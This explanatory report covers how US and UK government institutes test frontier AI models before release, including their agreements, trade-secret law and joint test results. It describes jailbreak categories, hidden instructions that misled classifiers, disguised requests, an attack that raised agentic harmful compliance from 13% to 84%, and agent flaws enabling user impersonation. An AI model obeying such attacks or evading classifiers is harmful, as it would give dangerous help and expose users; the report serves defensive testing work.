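# How AI developers and governments work together before a frontier model is released

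## What happens between a developer and government reviewers before a launch

In pre-release testing, outsiders examine an AI model, or the measures that guard against its misuse, before the public can use the model. Some of the outsiders who test frontier models, the most capable of their time, work for governments. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised them technical staff as well as access. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to "dedicate Anthropic technical staff to work alongside government evaluators" whenever a new model materially advances what AI can do in areas that matter to national security.

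In 2024 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements between its new AI Safety Institute and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. By May 2026 the institute had been renamed CAISI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month.

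### Why governments ask and developers agree

When a model goes on general release, attackers and defenders get access to it on the same day. The Congressional Research Service explained to members of Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that early access gives agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses before then. Officials also want to know how capable the technology has become and where the international competition stands. Britain's institute says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help companies make their systems more secure.

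In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave three reasons for taking part: government testers know things about national security that a software company does not, they notice faults that its staff miss, and their scrutiny builds trust in the product. This is OpenAI's own account of its motives, though testers did go on to find faults, which supports the second reason. OpenAI also has a political interest in taking part. It wants federal law to set a single national safety regime, with testing led by the federal government, and has argued that no state can match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that take part may face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own attack tests found.

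### The bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. It is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and experts from other agencies may join its evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies work with both institutes voluntarily, and neither institute can order a company to hand over a model or hold back a release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly set to keep new models from the British institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

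Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", the group for which the government asks for early access. The head of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, advises the NSA director on those decisions and had a consulting role in the design of the testing arrangements. The order gives neither of them a veto over a launch, and it expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

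### Four activities under one name

Cooperation between government reviewers and a developer can mean testing a model's capabilities, testing its safeguards, advising on who should get access to it, or approving its release. A company may accept one of these and refuse another.

Capability testing measures what a model can do without safeguards. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. One common version is the "helpful-only" model, which lacks certain guardrails and answers requests that the public version would refuse. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers disabled the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models and had them attack a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Both models breached it. Such results measure the danger that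 the safeguards have to contain, and the institute cautioned that they do not describe the models as the public uses them.

In safeguard testing, testers try to get dangerous help from the model with its protections in place. Developers use several protections at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists training that teaches the model to behave safely, classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it, scans of certain conversations, and automated searches for suspicious patterns across many of them. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it identifies as harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets its own to block more than strictly necessary. They are meant to stop plainly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find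 weaknesses in a program, which could come from the program's owner or a thief. They are also meant to stop some requests that are probably innocent, which the company calls a safety margin, so some honest users are refused.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak only produces answers within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to hurt anybody. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in its 2025 work with OpenAI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. For certain kinds of request, it also records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Safeguard tests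 are therefore more useful for estimating how much skill and time an attacker would need than for giving a pass-or-fail verdict.

Advice on access is more about who will use the model than about the model itself. The June 2026 order invites developers to work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure that use a covered frontier model before others do. Test results help inform the choice, but officials and the company still have to judge who can be trusted with the model's known abilities. Developers also stage access on their own initiative. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

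The order does not require developers to get legal approval from any American agency before a launch, but the US government has other powers. On 12 June 2026 it applied export controls to two Anthropic models released three days earlier, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June officials approved the return of one model to a set of American organisations, and by 30 June they had lifted the controls on both. During those weeks the government used export law, rather than a testing agreement, to decide who could use the models.

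### From first notice to publication

A review begins when a company tells officials that a model is coming. At that stage only the developer's staff can test the model, and government testers cannot request one they don't know about. OpenAI gave this notice publicly on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its staff had evaluated Astra, a model still in development, and concluded that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI promised that government agencies would test Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay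 the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Reviewers then get access to the model, which can take several forms. They may use it through an interface to the developer's servers, much as a customer would but on special terms. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which might otherwise have shut the testers out. Reviewers may also receive several versions of the model. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave both institutes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could work out an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters when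 the test itself is secret, as the cyber benchmark under the June 2026 order is.

Only the developer's engineers can prepare these versions, and the version they hand over may not be the last, so an early result can understate what a later version can do. After UK AISI published its pre-release results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the model. The newer checkpoint did better and became the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests attacks.

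Once testing starts, the developer's staff mostly explain their systems to the testers. Anthropic gave trusted government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the list of specific requests that its rules prohibit. It also let them see classifier scores, so they could tell how close an attempt came to getting through and adjust the next one, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether a request went through. OpenAI let UK AISI read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and built custom configurations as the results came in. Its staff met AISI about once a week from May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, while Anthropic kept up daily contact in critical phases. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the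 safeguards.

Inside knowledge of this kind also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for real attackers, who lack this knowledge, to discover. The help is still useful because testers with only a few weeks can find weaknesses that a patient criminal might take far longer to find. Staff also advise on running the tests safely. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside partners for their riskier evaluations. In October, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its own frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

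Reviewers then report their findings, and the developer's staff work out what went wrong. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's staff found that some called for engineering changes to the product, some for changes in how the company enforced its policies, and some for further training of the classifiers. Anthropic responded to a universal jailbreak from government testers by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that single flaw. Only the companies could make these repairs. The exchange sometimes continues after launch. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, but it found two new security flaws by attacking the released version. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Most of the public detail on this work comes from the companies, and NIST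 and UK AISI both referred readers to the developers' own posts.

Reviewers need to test each fix, because a change that blocks one attack may not block a similar one. OpenAI and UK AISI worked in rounds, with the institute probing a prototype, the company strengthening it and the institute probing again. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that, in the institute's view, monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. A technical problem can prevent the final test. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying that the final version worked, as The Decoder reported.

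These rounds can take little time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), SecureBio, a private tester, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the system's classifiers switched off, an early variant had rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, and an updated variant refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one of several layers. The testers could see it only because OpenAI had given them a version without the other layers.

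The developer's managers then decide whether to launch under their own company's rules, and they may weigh the reviewers' evidence as they see fit. OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 under its Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported no government order to do so.

At launch the developer usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's evaluations of how the model behaves and how well people can monitor it. Many readers therefore first see the government's findings in a document the company wrote. UK AISI also publishes its own reports, sometimes after the launch. Its December 2026 cyber results came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra. American practice has been less open on some points. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI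 did not provide for public transparency about testing. The White House completed its voluntary framework for cyber tests by early August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not released the text on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

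## The written agreements and the protection of shared information

When a developer gives CAISI an unprotected model and a list of its known weaknesses, the agreement it signed and general laws about trade secrets and public records help determine who else in the government will see them.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

NIST announced the first two agreements on 29 August 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, which would receive their major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also research together how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. By then 16 companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The memoranda went further because they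 let officials review the models themselves, as FedScoop explained in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

The Trump administration kept the agreements and gave them a different emphasis. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, re-established the institute as CAISI. The administration's AI Action Plan then told CAISI to work with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. CAISI renegotiated its existing agreements to fit the plan and Lutnick's directives. NIST disclosed this on 5 May 2026, when it announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it did not say when the renegotiation happened or list the changes. In 2024 NIST had written mainly about safe and trustworthy AI, whereas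 the 2026 announcement was mainly about national security and international competition.

NIST did not break down its count of more than 40 completed evaluations by company, and the agreements also cover assessments after release, so the total doesn't show how many launches CAISI examined in advance.

Six days later, the Department of Commerce's announcement of the three agreements had disappeared from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that the department and the White House had not immediately responded to questions about it. The old link later led to CAISI's site, and NIST's release is still online. The removal doesn't seem to have stopped the testing. In July two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that the centre was still testing frontier models (*Making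 CAISI the AI agency we need*). By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What kind of agreements these are

NIST summarised the agreements in press releases but did not publish the texts with them. Outsiders therefore know the general purpose of each agreement but not its confidentiality clauses. They also don't know whether a company can object to publication, or how much notice either side must give before it withdraws.

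The legal form of the 2024 agreements is fairly clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes memoranda of understanding as "non-legally binding agreements". On that reading, either company could have stopped sending models without breaking a contract. Trade press coverage of the 2026 agreements also called the earlier ones voluntary, as in Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). NIST called the 2026 documents only "agreements", a broader word that could cover either a memorandum or a binding contract.

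One possible form for these agreements is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. CAISI has signed at least one, with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computing between organisations. NIST announced the joint research in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

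*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* of the U.S. Code defines a CRADA as any agreement in which a federal laboratory and an outside party both contribute to specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. The government may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but it may not pay the partner. The partner may contribute any of these, as well as money. The definition excludes ordinary purchasing contracts.

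This definition depends on what the parties do, not on the document's title. An agreement under which a developer supplies a model and engineers, and CAISI supplies testers and computers, could fit it. But a laboratory director can sign a CRADA only with the agency's permission, and the head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject the agreement or demand changes. NIST's announcements don't identify the agreements with the five developers as CRADAs. Whether they are CRADAs matters because CRADAs have their own secrecy rules, which protect a company better than the general law does.

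CRADAs also include rules on inventions, which could apply if joint testing produced a new defence or testing tool. A company normally keeps the rights to anything its own employees invent alone, and in exchange the government gets a free licence to use it. If a laboratory employee makes the invention, the company can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use.

NIST has been more open about which officials take part. Experts from other agencies join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI can therefore expect people from other agencies to see at least some of its material.

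### The laws that protect a developer's secrets

If the agreements include confidentiality clauses, these could specify who may see which information. But the clauses would bind only the parties that accept them, and an agency cannot exempt itself from public-records law by contract. Developers therefore also depend on statutes to protect the information they share.

The most general of these is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose certain business information they learned through their work "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". This includes trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work". The Act would very probably cover the design of a classifier or a list of a model's weaknesses. Offenders can face a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must be removed from their jobs.

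According to archived guidance in the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, to convict an employee of leaking information, prosecutors must prove that the employee knew it was confidential, meaning that a law, a regulation or official agency policy forbade its disclosure. Clear labels on a developer's documents therefore help protect them, since a tester could otherwise plausibly claim not to have known they were confidential.

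The act is also limited to federal staff and some others, such as private-sector employees formally assigned to an agency under a federal exchange programme. It does not cover a British tester, or a developer's engineer who works beside government evaluators without a formal assignment and might overhear something about a competitor's model.

It is not obvious whether one official may share a developer's secrets with another. In one criminal case, the defendant contended that the act does not prohibit disclosure from one government employee to another. The Department of Justice replied in a brief to the Supreme Court that the text did cover the unauthorised disclosure in that case. The government was arguing as a party, so its position has less weight than a ruling. Still, a CAISI tester who wants to pass a developer's secrets to a colleague in another department would be wise to find a legal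 basis first.

The Freedom of Information Act creates a different risk for developers, because it lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. The exemption does not require agencies to withhold these records, but the Trade Secrets Act can make releasing them a crime, so together the two laws strongly protect a company's own documents.

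The legal status of CAISI's own findings is less clear. When a government tester discovers a jailbreak, the information comes from the tester rather than the company, so it may not count as information that the agency obtained from outside. The law on CRADAs covers both kinds of information. It forbids the disclosure of secrets that come from the partner. It also lets the laboratory's director protect the results of the research for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them. Five years is longer than most AI models stay in use, but since 2021 an agency has been able to authorise up to 30 years for information that needs longer to reach the market. The law gives nuclear technology as an example. Protecting results is optional, so a director could choose to publish them.

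These rules all govern disclosure, and none of them stops an agency from using what it has learned to regulate the developer. CAISI cannot impose restrictions itself, but its parent, the Department of Commerce, imposed the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director had reportedly been briefed on its technical capabilities. The tests seemed to have little influence on the decision, so this is weak evidence that testing leads to enforcement, but it shows that testers and the officials who impose restrictions can work in the same department. The Trade Secrets Act may require legal authority before a tester passes on a developer's secrets, even to a colleague in the department, but it doesn't bar officials who lawfully receive a test result from using it to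 justify a restriction.

A bill in Congress, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would change this. The House Science Committee has published the bill, and worked through its text in the last week of June 2026. The bill would give the centre a basis in statute, which it lacks now, and authorise $20 million a year for it, twice its regular allocation. It would exempt whatever developers share with the centre from freedom-of-information requests, whether or not the material counts as commercial. The centre could make that material public only if the developer agreed. Federal, state, local and tribal governments could not use the material to regulate the developer's related activities.

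Under such a law, companies would risk less by being candid and might share more information. But a regulator who learned of a danger through the centre might have to prove it again from other evidence before acting. The draft does not define "regulate", so lawyers could dispute whether an export control counts. It would let the centre's director publish any evaluation, but it would require consent before the centre published information from the developer. A report that mixed the tester's findings with the company's technical details could fall under both provisions.

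### Who may learn of a flaw in an unreleased model

Suppose a CAISI tester finds a jailbreak that makes an unreleased model explain how to produce a biological weapon. The tester found it using confidential design documents from the developer, company A. A competitor, company B, already sells a model with similar safeguards, and the same jailbreak might work on it.

CAISI can tell company A about the flaw. The secrets involved are the company's own, the 2024 memoranda provided for feedback on safety improvements, and the 2026 agreements are supposed to lead to voluntary product improvements. If the test took place in a classified environment, CAISI might have to withhold some details from company staff without a security clearance. For cyber capabilities, Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director decide when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers, according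 to Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Company A might therefore hear later, or in less detail, about a flaw that helps users break into computer networks than about one involving biology. It may then fix the flaw or launch anyway, since developers have no legal duty to follow CAISI's advice.

The tester may also want to consult a biologist in another agency. The agreements appear to allow this if the biologist is taking part in the evaluation or belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce. Otherwise the tester needs some other authorization, and company A's written consent would be the safest. The biologist, as a federal employee, would then have to keep the secret too.

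Some requests from inside the government would be harder to judge. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during purchasing. If company A were bidding for a contract, buyers would want to know about the jailbreak, but a memorandum about purchasing does not obviously cover secrets from pre-release testing. The White House might also ask. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026, carried by ABC News). An informal channel would make it harder to establish afterwards who had authorised a disclosure.

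Company B is the most difficult case. Its customers may already be at risk, and CAISI's job of protecting the private sector is a good reason to warn it. But the tester found the jailbreak using company A's design documents and isn't allowed to share them. Even a description of the attack might reveal how company A's safeguards work. The Trade Secrets Act covers information that "concerns or relates to" a company's processes, which is broad enough that a careful lawyer would hesitate to approve a warning.

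CAISI has two safer options. First, it can ask company A either to let it share the method or to warn the competitor directly. Second, if company B also has an agreement, CAISI can test company B's model and report what it finds without mentioning company A. The second option works best if testers who never saw company A's documents can find the jailbreak themselves. Otherwise, company A could complain that its secrets had guided the test. The bill in Congress would not clearly solve this problem, since it restricts making information "public", and a private warning to one competitor arguably doesn't do that.

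Britain is the ally most likely to hear of the flaw. The American and British institutes have a memorandum on working together, which Transformer described as covering both research and model testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also knew from the start that the two institutes planned to cooperate on feedback. NIST did not mention Britain when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so the basis for sharing their secrets is less clear. A memorandum between two institutes may not provide the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires, and the act would not bind the British staff who received the information. Company A can avoid the problem by giving UK AISI access directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The bill would expressly allow the American centre to share information with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that the law treats as foreign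 adversaries.

The public would normally have to wait until company A had fixed the jailbreak, because publishing it sooner would help attackers. A journalist could then file a freedom-of-information request, but CAISI would probably withhold company A's documents under Exemption 4. CAISI could more easily withhold its own description of the flaw if the agreement were a CRADA and the director had chosen to protect the results.

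CAISI could also publish the finding on its own initiative, but since June 2026 it has had less freedom to do so. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report from that month that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. Budd, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office asking that publication resume, arguing that open findings help later researchers and the field as a whole (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick why CAISI no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (*Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)).

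The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but it had not stopped entirely. NIST's list of CAISI updates includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI could examine them without promising secrecy to their developer.

The public is more likely to learn about a jailbreak in an unreleased American model from the developer's system card. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found nothing the companies thought worth reporting, or the companies may have left out its findings.

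## Joint tests by the American and British institutes, 2024 and 2025

The American institute (then called US AISI, later CAISI) and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release, and published a long technical report on each at the end of 2024. They had never before shared results from testing the same model in parallel, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). In 2025 the institutes worked with the same two companies for months at a time, mostly on safeguards, and largely left it to the companies to describe the work.

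### Two models tested before release in 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the results followed 13 days later, on 18 December. Both companies had received initial findings before launch, but their customers had little information about the tests. The introduction to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* has one sentence on the joint test. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that the institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that the card does not include the results.

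NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both say only that the institutes had access for "a limited period". The institutes first ran a set of trial tasks, checked the results for faults in their own set-up, adjusted their prompts and software, and then ran the full tests. This took longer with o1 because the early version they received often made errors when it used software tools or formatted its answers. The testers added simple mechanisms to help it recover, but problems remained after the first full run, so they made more repairs and ran everything again.

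The institutes tested Sonnet in four domains: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. They tested o1 in only the first three. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) disclosed in their *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* of o1 that the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public model, so a safeguard test would have revealed little about the finished product. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and interpretation. Other agencies also helped the American institute with o1. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security advised on biology.

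In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent that could use software tools over many steps. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result, repeating this until the model solved the task or reached a limit. In the hacking challenges, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. The American testers gave each model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

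The institutes ran the same tests on older models to judge whether each new one added much to what the public could already use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1 with all four. They did not run every test on every comparison model. The main success rates were as follows.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
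|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (American) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks for a technical non-expert (British) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks for an apprentice (British) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (American) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (British) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (British) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

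An "apprentice" here is someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In the machine-learning test, a score of 0% meant the model improved nothing, and 100% meant it matched the best human result.

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet trailed the best comparison model by one of the 40 challenges in the American hacking test, and it led by one of the 14 apprentice-level tasks in the British test. The clearest advance was o1's result in the American hacking test. It solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model solved, although the margin of error was about eight percentage points. The challenges came from competitions, so the testers knew the fastest human team's time for each. These times ranged up to almost 25 hours, and in both reports no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team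 more than 75 minutes.

The British figures also changed between the two reports. In November, UK AISI reported that the upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice-level tasks. In December, as a comparison model for o1, it scored 46%. By then the testers were using the released version and counted 13 tasks at this level instead of 14, and chance or changes in the test software may also have contributed. The ten-point difference is larger than Sonnet's original lead over its predecessor. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's own score on these tasks. Its summary gives 46%, but its results section and NIST's page both give 36%.

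UK AISI also had people work alongside Sonnet on tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On one task that required the skills of an experienced professional, the model consistently found two of three planted weaknesses but could not complete the central part even with extra hints. This kind of test is more informative than an automated score about what a criminal could do with a model as an assistant, but it takes up experts' time, and UK AISI tried it on only three tasks.

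UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models, so the institutes published only the American ones. The American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public collection. In their *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared the model with PhD-level experts. Sonnet did clearly worse than the experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on questions about tables. It did slightly better than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences once the testers let it write and run code. Access to the same tools also raised o1's scores. The testers did not ask about biological weapons, and they suggested that trials in which people carry out laboratory work with a model's help would be a better guide to real danger.

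### The safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In the safeguard tests, both institutes easily got past Sonnet's protections. The American institute used variants of public jailbreaks, and the model answered most of the harmful requests in every category tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had written for the previous Sonnet. Without any changes, the attack got answers to 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. Another simple attack, used when the model was working as an agent, raised the share of harmful tasks the model complied with from 13% to 84%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

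Jailbreaking a model sometimes makes its answers worse, which would make an attack less dangerous than it looks. UK AISI checked for this by applying its main attack to harmless graduate-level science questions. Sonnet answered 60.6% of them correctly without the attack and 60.1% with it, so the attack barely reduced its accuracy.

The institutes wrote that these results were consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems, so Sonnet's safeguards were not unusually weak. Weak safeguards also matter less on a less capable model, and on most of the biology questions Sonnet did not outperform experts. Anthropic's staff had separately examined Sonnet's new ability to operate a computer and found no indicators of catastrophic risk.

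### What the testers said about their own results

US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat their results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release", and they repeated the warning for o1. They had measured a few abilities of an early version over a short time. They expected users, who have far more time, to get more out of Sonnet and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

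The tests could have made the models look weaker than they were. The institutes spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so an attacker with a larger budget might have had more success. UK AISI tried only one agent design in its cyber tests. During the Sonnet test, the model's performance rose after UK AISI staff fixed faults in their tools. UK AISI wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities, and both institutes added that a version of o1 better adapted to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

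Scores can also be too high, for example if a model's training data included the answers to public tasks. UK AISI therefore wrote 32 of its 47 cyber tasks privately. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could be a sign that it had trained on answers to the public ones, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

### Repeated testing in 2025

OpenAI relied more heavily on its safeguards when it launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It classed the product as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level that the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could do this but chose the level as a precaution, which required matching safeguards. It made the same choice for the reasoning model in GPT-5 on 7 August, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*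 (2025). OpenAI could no longer rule out that users might get such help from either system if the safeguards failed.

UK AISI had begun to attack OpenAI's biological safeguards in May, with a team of jailbreaking and biosecurity experts. The rounds of attack and repair continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, along with its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

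The testers also attacked the complete product, which OpenAI found especially useful. They discovered configuration faults in its protections that could let some harmful material through unchecked. Tests of the model or a classifier alone would not have revealed these faults. OpenAI corrected the configuration. It also collected the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitoring systems and tested later versions against all of them. OpenAI could then check for itself whether a change had reopened an old weakness, though finding new ones still required another round of testing by the institute.

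Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that UK AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI patched all of them before release. The article's writer knew of no earlier case in which a government body had directly made a model safer. The institutes' 2024 reports described weaknesses in Sonnet's safeguards but no repairs.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, and they later found two security flaws in the released version. The flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker, under certain circumstances, take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they built a demonstration attack that succeeded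 about half the time. They reported it to OpenAI at once.

OpenAI took one business day to repair the flaws, measured from that report rather than from the launch, and did not say how long they had been open to attack. The quick repair is good evidence that direct contact between technical teams is useful. Persistence also mattered, since a team with a few days and a fixed list of tests might have recorded two harmless faults and moved on.

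Anthropic first consulted the institutes and later gave them continuing access at various stages of a model's development. Both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued with newer versions afterwards. Anthropic reported that government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, including some that let hidden instructions mislead the classifiers and others that let disguised requests through. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

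Besides the redesign that followed one universal jailbreak, Anthropic patched the weaknesses involving hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. In September 2025 it was still using the most recent universal jailbreak to improve its defences. The institutes also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about how it would monitor a released model and respond to an attack, and pointed out where its account of the risks needed more evidence.

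### The case for deeper access

Both companies concluded that government testers find more weaknesses when they have more information about the system. A tester who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether the model itself declined, a classifier blocked the answer, or the request broke an unfamiliar rule. With the internal material that Anthropic shared, testers could tell these cases apart and concentrate on the weakest part of the system, which Anthropic contrasted with "searching blindly for weaknesses".

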